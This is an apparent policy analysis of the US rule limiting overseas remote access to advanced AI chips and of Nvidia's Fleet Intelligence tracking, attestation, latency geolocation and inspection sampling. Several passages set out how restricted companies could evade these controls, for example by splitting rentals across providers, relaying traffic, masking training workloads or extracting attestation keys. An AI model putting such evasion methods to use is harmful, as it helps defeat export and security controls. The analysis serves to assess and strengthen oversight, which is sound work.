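Its main provision, section 744.24 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to certain data centres outside the United States. The requirement applies if the sender knows that the data centre "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to restricted companies. TPP, or total processing performance, is the US government's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips. A company is restricted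 if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings that work together. The rule counts "linked data centers" as one if their networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", according to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026). The link can be digital as well as physical.

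The rule also covers work done through intermediaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies when a data centre's customer trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them or provides models to one. The rule could therefore apply to a data centre that rented 1,000 H100s to a Japanese start-up if the start-up supplied its model to a Chinese retailer.

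To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a supplier must now be able to produce "sufficient information" about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether restricted persons own or control any of its customers. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, that is a red flag, and the rule presumes that the supplier knows of the forbidden use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the use of an opaque reseller among the arrangements that can trigger the licence requirement.

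This makes ignorance much less useful to a supplier. A server maker that asked a buyer about its renters and got no answer could once have argued that it had no evidence of a problem, but it now has to resolve the question before it ships.

It is less clear how much the supplier will learn. According to National Law Review, the rule requires the supplier to collect the data centre's customer screening, while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the requirement as covering information about screening practices and procedures. If the second reading is right, Nvidia could comply by obtaining a good description of how an operator checks its customers, without seeing a customer list.

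A chip can also come under the rule after the sale, without moving, because BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country. A Malaysian operator that lawfully bought servers in 2025 needs a licence if it signs a large Chinese tenant in 2027. Whoever holds the chips is responsible, even if they had no part in importing them.

If the original supplier ships without a licence, it must warn the buyer in writing about later changes of use. But the rule covers what the supplier knew at the time of its own transaction. An operator could answer every question honestly in March and take on a restricted tenant in April, and Nvidia might hear nothing until the operator ordered more servers.

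Operators that were already renting a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and notes that applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect that anything above 12 million TPP counts. Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a company that plans to buy more chips but less so if it already has enough.

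The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. According to a summary in National Law Review (2026), the reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the product, quantity and TPP. BIS will get a regular record of where American companies are putting chips in these countries, but because the reports cover shipments, a cloud customer who starts renting the chips later will not appear in them.

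American cloud companies still need a licence if their data centres abroad serve restricted tenants above the limit. The rule's text does not cover the same rental from a data centre inside the United States, because the chips have not been exported. A Chinese company that lost its cluster in Malaysia could try to rent one in Virginia, and this rule would not stop it.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

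National Law Review puts an H100 at 15,832 TPP, so it takes 758 to exceed the limit. It takes only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A rack of 72 GB300 chips, like the one that turned up in Shanghai, has about 3.9 million TPP, so three racks fall just under the limit and four exceed it.

The limit is lower than the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing, which BIS never enforced and has rescinded. That rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The old limit applied to chips shipped to a customer, though, while the new one applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use.

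The limit is 12,000,000 TPP, where TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers, so for a training run the limit equals a peak speed of 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. This is the combined peak speed of about 758 H100s.

Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that they achieve 40% of their peak speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. The total is

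7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. A restricted company just under the limit could therefore do about a tenth of that work in 90 days and all of it in roughly 27 months.

A tenth of GPT-4's training compute is still enough for a capable model, because developers have learned to get more out of each operation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the full training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with similar computing speed but slower connections between chips. A company with 757 H100s could supply that many chip-hours in about five months. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments, which can also take a lot of computing power.

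The new limit and the older 50% test also restrict different tenants. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that in early November, before the rule came out, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Under that condition, Chinese tenants could have rented 4,900 H100s in a data centre with 10,000, more than six times the new limit of 12 million TPP. A Chinese company that rents an entire data centre of 700 H100s stays below the new limit but fails the 50% test.

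A tenant can pass both tests by renting 700 H100s in a data centre that has at least 1,400.

### Ten small clusters

A restricted company can stay under the limit at each provider by splitting its rentals among several. Suppose it rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Each operator provides about 11 million TPP, which is under the limit, but together they provide about 111 million, more than nine times the limit. At 40% of peak speed, the 7,000 chips would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, roughly the estimate for training GPT-4.

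The company would probably not get all of that for a single model. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results constantly, and the internet is far slower than the cables inside a data centre. But researchers are finding ways to reduce the traffic. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, with equally good results. It is harder to show that this works as well at the scale of GPT-4.

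Much AI work can be split across clusters that are not connected to each other. A developer can test ten designs in ten places, use some clusters to generate training data for another, or serve customers in different countries from different providers. Splitting these jobs requires little beyond some extra administration.

If the tenant used its own software to connect the ten clusters, BIS might argue that they had become linked data centres. But each operator would see only encrypted traffic to an outside address and would have no obvious reason to think that nine other clusters were involved, so it would be very unlikely to have the knowledge that the rule requires.

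According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule does not clearly say whether an operator has to add together the computing power it rents to separate restricted customers. If the operator does not have to, two Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s from it in the same data centre and stay below the limit.

To catch a tenant splitting its rentals across many operators, somebody would have to add them up. Nvidia is better placed to do this than any single operator, because its chips are in most of these data centres and suppliers must now ask for know-your-customer information. But it would need names and quantities from every operator, and the tenant would have to rent under names that Nvidia could connect. The rule requires suppliers to check each data centre they supply, but nothing in its published know-your-customer duties requires them to combine the answers.

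Electricity records would not reveal a cluster just under the limit either. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster at the limit draws about one megawatt before cooling. BIS guidance from May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. Malaysia's trade minister says data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But in a 50-megawatt building, a tenant just under the limit would account for only 2% of the power.

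### Can an operator recognise training?

The rule makes one exception that depends on what the chips compute. An operator may exceed the limit without a licence if restricted companies use the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses which videos or products a user sees. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. Any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software is excluded. (Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available, because the rule's preamble says operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.)

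ByteDance is an obvious candidate for the exception, since TikTok depends on a recommender system. But ByteDance also develops language models and could use the same GPUs for both. An operator that relied on the exception would have to know which of the two its tenant was running.

Cloud operators can learn something about how a tenant uses rented chips without reading the tenant's data. When a developer trains a large model, hundreds or thousands of chips usually run at a steady, heavy load for weeks, pausing together at regular intervals to exchange results or save progress. The chips send a lot of data to each other and little outside. When a company serves a finished model to the public, the load tends to rise and fall with the time of day, and many small requests arrive from outside.

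Copos and Peisert, in *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), tested whether power use alone could identify a program. They measured a rack of computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory running various scientific benchmarks. Their method recognised particular programs with precision and recall of up to 95%, so at best about one in twenty of its identifications was wrong and it missed about one in twenty of the programs it was looking for.

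These results are encouraging, but recognising a known benchmark is easier than recognising any possible training run. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common forbidden training is. Suppose an operator has 1,000 large rentals, of which ten involve forbidden training, and a classifier catches 95% of those ten but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. The classifier would raise about 59 alarms, of which only nine or ten would be correct. The operator could use the alarms to decide whom to question, but cutting tenants off on that evidence alone would be reckless.

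Modern training can also be hard to tell from other work. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from their scores, which means that many of the chips do the same work as chips that serve customers. Using a finished model to process millions of documents overnight creates a steady, heavy load that could look like training. Telling whether a developer is training a recommender system or a language model might be harder still, because both are trained on large clusters.

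A tenant trying to hide its training could also change the pattern, for example by adding useless work to fill the pauses or by slowing some of the chips, but this would waste computing power it has paid for. It matters a great deal how much it would have to waste to fool a good classifier, and tests on ordinary benchmarks cannot measure that.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that cloud providers should keep records of their large customers and verify some of what those customers tell them. Verifying a claim is easier than identifying an unknown workload. If a customer says it runs a recommender system for shoppers in Thailand, the provider can look for traffic from Thailand that rises when people there are awake. If there is none, the provider has good reason to ask questions.

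### What Microsoft learned from outside

Microsoft's dealings with an Israeli military unit show how much a provider can find out without opening a customer's files. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company ordered a review.

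On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages, and had not looked at the customer's content. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

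Microsoft therefore acted on roughly the kind of information that the table above lists for the operator: who the customer was, which services it paid for, how much it used and where. None of this could show that the stored files were phone calls. That information came from the journalists, whose sources knew what the unit was doing.

Microsoft already had most of those business records during an earlier review, announced in May 2025, which found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people. Storing large amounts of data in the Netherlands is not suspicious in itself. The records became useful once someone outside the company made a specific allegation to check them against.

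The case was also easier than most AI chip rentals. Microsoft had a direct contract with a government ministry, and its staff had worked with the customer for years. An operator that rents bare-metal servers to a reseller has fewer records and may never have spoken to the tenant.

Cutting off the services did not necessarily stop the surveillance, because a provider can enforce its terms only on its own machines and a customer with money can move elsewhere. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and, according to the newspaper's sources, planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

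### When the chip designer is also the cloud company

Google designs its own accelerators, tensor processing units (TPUs), and for most of their history it has kept them in its own data centres and rented them out through Google Cloud. Because Google is both the chip supplier and the operator, it can see where a TPU is and which account is using it without relying on a server maker or distributor. It can also measure chip-hours, power and traffic itself. Amazon is in a similar position with its Trainium chips.

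Google can also act faster than Nvidia. When Nvidia blocked Megaspeed, Megaspeed kept the chips it already had and could still rent them out. Google could disable a tenant's account and regain use of the chips the same day, without going to court or persuading another company to help.

But Google can't tell who is behind an account just because it owns the chips. A customer can build a service on rented TPUs and sell it to others, or hide its owners behind a subsidiary. Google also promises its cloud customers that it will process their data only as they instruct, so it has as much trouble as any other operator telling workloads apart. And if a customer splits its work between Google and Amazon, neither company can see the work running on the other's chips.

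Nvidia can see a little of what Google sees about end use through the computing power it rents back from its own customers. If it lets another company use that capacity, it can learn at least who the direct user is. This doesn't show it who uses the rest of the same data centre, where the operator chooses the tenants.

Google has begun to supply TPUs for other companies' data centres. To find out who rents those chips, it will have to ask the operator, as Nvidia does.

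## What can software and inspections verify after a sale?

A supplier can check some of what an operator tells it about its chips through software that reports from the servers over the internet and through on-site inspections. Nvidia uses both. Its reporting software, Fleet Intelligence, began as an optional maintenance tool, but on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it.

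### What the software collects

Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025 as a service that operators could install to keep more of their GPUs running. The operator puts a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends information about the machine to Nvidia's cloud service, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard. The agent cannot change a GPU's settings or switch it off. In May 2026, Nvidia made the service generally available and said it was releasing the agent's source code, so customers can check what the agent sends (Nvidia, 2026).

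According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent reports each GPU's serial number and a second unique identifier, its firmware and driver versions, when the server last started and the server's public internet address. It also sends a stream of measurements, including clock speeds, memory use and errors. Most of this helps engineers find failing parts. An investigator would mainly want the serial number and the internet address. These details do not include the name of whoever is renting the server.

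The measurements give a rough idea of how hard each GPU is working, which is more than Nvidia ordinarily learns about a rented chip. In principle, someone could search them for the long, steady loads that training tends to produce, but they would get the same false alarms as a cloud operator doing the same search.

The agent runs in the server's ordinary operating system, which the tenant controls in a bare-metal rental. The tenant could therefore remove the agent, so a neocloud that has promised Nvidia to run it would need a lease clause forbidding its removal. Like other flow-down clauses, this one would be weak because Nvidia has no contract with the tenant.

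### How Nvidia checks a chip's identity

A dishonest operator could alter the agent to send a false serial number over the internet. Attestation is meant to solve this problem with a digital signature, which a device produces with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. Nvidia issues certificates that tie these keys to genuine GPUs.

Nvidia's technical post describes the procedure. The agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, and the GPU signs them. The agent then sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values Nvidia produced when it built the firmware. The service returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, and the operator can see the result. The check runs daily or whenever the operator requests it.

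A pass is good evidence that a genuine, unaltered Nvidia GPU was running that day. The non-working replicas in the Supermicro-linked case could not have passed, even with labels moved onto them.

However, Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It can monitor the older Hopper chips but not attest them. That is a serious gap for anyone investigating smuggling, because the servers in the Earthmade order contained Hopper chips, and so did most of the 240,000 that The Information says one network moved. Nvidia already offers attestation on the H100, a Hopper chip, as part of its confidential computing feature, which protects data during processing. The limit may therefore be in the service rather than the hardware.

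It is not entirely clear who will check the results. Nvidia's cloud service processes the data, but *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. Nvidia's November announcement says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits", which suggests that the operator would prepare a report for officials. *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* (TechRadar) instead describes Nvidia verifying them during BIS inspections. An operator that prepares its own report can leave out servers it never enrolled, so someone would have to compare the report with sales records.

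### What a response time says about distance

Attestation shows which chip is running but not where it is. To locate the chip, Fleet Intelligence combines its other data with latency, the time a message takes to travel between the GPU and Nvidia's servers, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), from the minor outlet EconoTimes.

The method depends on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways. If a server at a known place (a landmark) sends a question and gets the answer after a certain time, then

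maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond.

If the chip responds after 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and equipment along the route adds delay.

Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a server there needs at least 38 milliseconds to reply to a landmark server in Singapore. The server's owner can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than that. A server in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, might reply in under 10 milliseconds, which would show that it is not in mainland China.

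Latency can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. A response after 60 milliseconds could come from Shanghai, or from Kuala Lumpur over a congested line. To deal with congestion, the landmark can send hundreds of requests and keep the fastest response. If an operator in Kuala Lumpur never returns a fast response, it should explain why.

Timing also exposes the common trick of hiding a server's location behind a relay. Someone in Shanghai can send traffic through a relay in Singapore, so that the server appears to have a Singapore internet address. But the landmark's message still has to travel to Shanghai and back, so the reply takes longer than it would from a server in Singapore.

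The relay could answer the test itself if the reply did not require the GPU's secret key. A sound test therefore sends the GPU a fresh random number to sign and times the signed reply. If signing takes five milliseconds, the GPU could be 500 kilometres farther away, unless the landmark knows the signing time and subtracts it. Nvidia's technical post explains the signature but not the timing, so outsiders cannot tell whether Fleet Intelligence times the signed reply. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, says the location estimate is about as accurate as one based on an internet address. That is usually enough to identify the country if nobody is trying to cheat.

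Latency is a much better test of a chip's location for Malaysia and Singapore, where many of the alleged smuggling routes run, than for a data centre near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from that border, so a landmark there would have to receive a chip's reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to show that the chip was on the Vietnamese side. The chip could take longer than that just to sign the reply. GPS would not help much, since its signals barely reach the inside of a data centre and are fairly easy to fake.

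### The requirement of 30 November

Nvidia had already started to require the tool for some cloud companies in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported earlier in November that cloud companies there had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, which Nvidia could withhold from companies that did not enrol. Nvidia did not say whether existing partners also had to enrol.

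The new requirement covers all neoclouds outside the United States. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor the exact method for checking locations during an audit. TechRadar adds that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. Nvidia's obvious sanction would be to refuse further sales. The sentence announcing the requirement also does not mention servers that neoclouds already own.

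Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. At a conference in October 2025, Huang said Nvidia had shipped about four million Hopper GPUs outside China and six million Blackwell GPUs. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package as separate GPUs, so the total is about seven million chips if each package counts as one. Fleet Intelligence would cover about 1.4% of them. The true share is probably lower, because Nvidia has shipped many more chips since then, although operators will have retired some of the old ones.

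Nvidia's tool also covers fewer GPUs than companies in South Korea alone plan to install, which is more than 250,000 according to the financial-data site Quiver Quantitative. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If the estimate is right, that is more than four times the number of GPUs the tool covers.

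Nvidia has not published what share of the GPUs at foreign neoclouds the tool covers. That figure would be more useful than the total of 100,000, since the rule is about those GPUs. The total could include many GPUs at American neoclouds, because Lambda, a neocloud based in California, was an early tester of the service.

The rule also leaves out distributors, ordinary businesses and anyone else who buys servers without renting them out, so a smuggler could avoid it by setting up a company that claims to design cars. It is now harder for a front company to pose as a neocloud. In an audit, BIS could ask the company to show working GPUs with the right identities in the right country, which it could not do if the servers were in Shanghai. The company could still delay by claiming that the servers had not been unpacked, because Nvidia has announced no deadline for connecting them.

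### When a chip stops reporting

Fleet Intelligence is very unlikely to find a smuggled chip in China, because whoever has it can remove the software agent or keep the server off the internet. The tool can show that a chip has stopped reporting from the place where it should be. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs doubted the original, voluntary version mainly because an operator with something to hide could decline to take part. Making the tool compulsory helps, because a missing report then breaks a rule.

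A GPU can fail to report for legitimate reasons. Servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months, some are under repair, and a bank or defence ministry may keep its machines off the internet for security. Suppose an operator has 10,000 GPUs and 3% of them don't report on an ordinary day. A smuggler who removed 200 could hide them among the 300 that normally don't report. Smuggled GPUs, unlike repaired ones, don't start reporting again, so a supplier should look for GPUs that haven't reported for two or three months. This would give it a fairly short list of serial numbers to ask about.

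A thief who extracted a GPU's secret key could defeat both the identity check and the timing check by putting the key in a cheap computer in Singapore. That computer would respond to every query quickly and with a valid signature while the GPU ran in Shanghai. If every GPU has its own key, the thief must repeat the extraction for each one, which might be worth the trouble for a few hundred chips but hardly for a hundred thousand. Theft of the key Nvidia uses to certify all the others would be far worse.

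In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described a device costing less than $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors and undermine the protections that Nvidia GPUs offer when they work with those processors. They did not extract a key from a GPU. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a smuggler already has.

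Even perfect tracking would not have flagged the plan for Aolani to rent computing power to ByteDance, because the chips would have stayed where they were supposed to be.

### Why sixty servers can be enough

An inspector can catch some of what the software misses without checking every machine. Suppose a data centre should hold several thousand servers, but 5% of them are missing. If the inspector randomly chooses 60 of the servers that should be there, the chance that all 60 are present is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

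In general, if a share *p* of the servers is missing and the inspector checks *n*, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The number of servers an inspector must check depends heavily on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the data centre, provided the data centre is much larger than the sample. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing server, the inspector must check 29 servers if 10% are missing, 299 if 1% are missing and 2,995 if 0.1% are missing. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a front company that has shipped most of its servers to China, but poor at catching an employee who has sold three.

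The calculation works only if the inspector draws the sample from a list of the servers the supplier sold. An inspector who picks racks at random while walking the aisles will never pick a missing server. The calculation also fails if the operator chooses the sample, because an operator that has shipped away half of 5,000 servers can still show the inspector 60 real ones, or even 2,000.

The inspector also has to switch each machine on and verify its electronic identity through a cryptographically signed response. Checking stickers is not enough, because they can be moved onto dummy machines, as the defendants in the Supermicro-linked case allegedly did. If inspectors compare their lists from different sites, electronic identities also reveal whether an operator has moved the same servers from one site to the next ahead of them.

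An estimate of missing servers based on a sample of boxes is unreliable unless the inspector counts each box the host refuses to open as a missing server. If a host keeps 200 of its 1,000 boxes closed, sampling the other 800 gives no information about the 200. Tom's Hardware quotes Huang as saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs at Megaspeed, which is hard to reconcile with the closed boxes there unless he meant a different visit.

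An inspection shows only what is at a site that day, and servers can be moved the next morning. Software reports every day but is easier to evade, so the two work better together. Nvidia says it will continue its "post-shipment verifications" at customers' sites. Its inspectors could check the GPUs that have gone longest without reporting, to follow up specific suspicions, and a random sample of the rest, to have a chance of catching forged reports. Nvidia has not published how it chooses what to inspect or how often it finds something missing.

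### Can anyone verify what a chip computes?

A supplier that wants to know whether a tenant trained a dangerous model needs more than identity and location. Researchers have proposed several ways to check a developer's account of its training, and some have built prototypes that work on small models, usually with the developer's cooperation.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model in their memory. The developer would keep a detailed record of its training runs, and an inspector could later take some of the fingerprints and ask the developer to show which run each one came from. A large run uses many chips for a long time, so the inspector would very probably catch it even if each chip rarely recorded a fingerprint. Shavit presented only a design, which would need chips that record fingerprints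 securely and an inspector who knows where all the chips are.

A verifier can also check a training run by repeating part of it. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues had the developer save copies of the model during training and record the order of the training data. The verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the next few steps and checks whether it arrives at the next copy. The researchers tested this on small image-recognition models. The results never match exactly, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently each time, so the verifier has to allow some error. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang and colleagues exploited that allowance to forge records with much less computing power than honest training needs.

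*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes tests that make such forgery harder. They rely on a language model doing slightly better on text it has just seen than on similar text it has not. If a developer claims that the model saw a certain batch of data at a certain moment, the verifier can check whether the copy saved at that moment shows this effect. In experiments that included a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the tests caught all the attacks then known from earlier research. But the verifier needs the saved models and the data, and developers guard both so closely that few would give them to a chip supplier.

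Cryptography could avoid that problem. A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the data behind it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports such proofs for an image model with 10 million parameters. Each training step took about 15 minutes to prove, although a GPU can perform a step of that size in a fraction of a second. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, more than 60,000 times as many, and training it took many thousands of steps. The method would have to become enormously faster to work on a model that large.

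It may be easier to verify the size of a cluster than what runs on it. In a 2024 report for RAND, Kulp and colleagues discussed chips that would exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. A supplier could sell a cluster large enough to serve customers but too small for the biggest training runs, without needing to look at anyone's data. The idea would suit the new US limit on remote access, but it would need new hardware, and a tenant could still split work across several clusters if it did not require fast connections.

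No public experiment appears to have verified a training run at the scale of today's largest models. No one has publicly shown how to catch a developer who spreads a run over several cloud companies and lies to all of them. For now, a supplier that wants to know what a tenant is computing has to rely on the tenant's word, the operator's records or a whistleblower.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require something like Fleet Intelligence. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced AI chips have a way to verify their location before being exported. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the December 2026 version directs the department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion to countries such as China.

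Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, said in November that the draft would accept inspections of facilities, attestations by companies (formal statements, not cryptographic signatures from chips) or location signals from the chips. If the Commerce Department accepted a company's statement alone, a dishonest buyer could comply by signing a false one. Location signals are the hardest of the three to evade and the cheapest, according to an analysis that Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) attributes to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.

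The bill would also require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). This could matter as much as the tracking. Under a voluntary system, a supplier that notices 500 GPUs are sending no signal may prefer to settle the matter privately with a good customer. With a duty to report, it would risk a penalty for doing so. But the duty applies only once a supplier suspects something, so it would work much better if the law also required suppliers to look for signs of diversion.

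As of 4 December 2026, the bill was not law. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved adding it to the annual defence bill the day before, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it. Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would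 require foreign neoclouds to use a tool for verifying location. That makes it hard for Nvidia to claim that the basic idea is infeasible, at least for its newer chips. "Untested" is still fair, because nobody has published a trial in which skilled people tried to fool the system.

Some of the bill's supporters have a commercial interest in it. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, relaying NBC, reports in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026) that three developers of location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders to support the bill and acknowledged that they would benefit. The companies argued that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales.

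### Would tracking make the chips less secure?

Nvidia used to object to tracking on grounds of security as well as feasibility. In August 2025 David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. He compared them to the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s that let the government read protected messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned it. Nvidia also worried about how customers would react. A week before Reber wrote, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in its H20 chip and had cited American proposals to track chips.

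Supporters of tracking reply that a location check does not need a backdoor or a kill switch. The GPU only has to sign a random number and send it back, without giving anyone access to the customer's data or control over the machine. Fleet Intelligence supports this argument, because Nvidia introduced it while still insisting that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", and customers can read the agent's code.

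The reply is less convincing on the data the service gathers. Fleet Intelligence collects the internet address, operating-system version and driver version of every enrolled server. Anyone who broke into the service could learn which data centres were running software with known flaws, and foreign governments may not want an American company to hold such a list. A tool designed only to verify location could collect much less, because it would need just the chip's identity, the signed answer and the time the answer took. Nvidia's tool collects more because it is also a maintenance service.

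The security objection is much stronger against chips that can be switched off remotely. The Chip Security Act does not include a remote shutoff, so if Nvidia learned that a rack was running in Shanghai, it could report the rack but not stop it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, Infobae reports. Companies would need a licence to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. That would make smuggled chips far less useful, but a fault in the licensing system, or a hacker who took control of it, could shut down legitimate data centres.

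## What would monitoring cost, and who would pay?

Checking who bought an AI chip, where it is and who rents it would probably cost around $100 a year for a chip that sells for about $45,000. Much of that estimate rests on assumptions, but cost would be the main obstacle only if they were badly wrong. By comparison, holding a shipment back for three days could cost as much as monitoring its chips for a year.

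The $45,000 price per GB300 is inferred from Bloomberg's figures for Megaspeed's imports, as relayed by Stanciuc. The declared value may include part of the server around each chip, so the chip alone may cost less.

### What Nvidia spends now

About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees, or roughly one in 1,200, work on global trade compliance, according to a New York Times investigation relayed by Korea JoongAng Daily. Assuming each costs the company $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, the team costs about $11 million a year. Nvidia took in that much revenue every 12 minutes in the quarter to October 2026.

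The real figure could be higher, because the estimate excludes outside lawyers and the engineers who build the tracking software. But a trade compliance team usually also handles tariffs and customs paperwork, so some of the three dozen people may not work on chip diversion at all.

The Times also found that Nvidia has spent more on lobbying in Washington since 2022 than on expanding the compliance team. The team's whole budget may still be larger than the lobbying budget, but the finding suggests that Nvidia could have afforded more compliance staff. Ten times as many would cost about $108 million a year, or 0.05% of its fiscal 2026 revenue.

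More staff might have helped Nvidia track Megaspeed's purchases, which it undercounted by 50,000 chips. An analyst who spent a year on that one customer would have cost $300,000, or $6 per uncounted chip. But the analyst would still have needed the server makers' records. And if Nvidia sometimes ignored its own block list, as the Times concluded, better research would not have stopped the deliveries.

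### Official estimates mostly count forms

US agencies must estimate how long their paperwork takes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives 29.7 minutes for the agency's standard application form. If an employee costs $300,000 a year and works 2,000 hours, or $150 an hour, each form costs about $74 in staff time.

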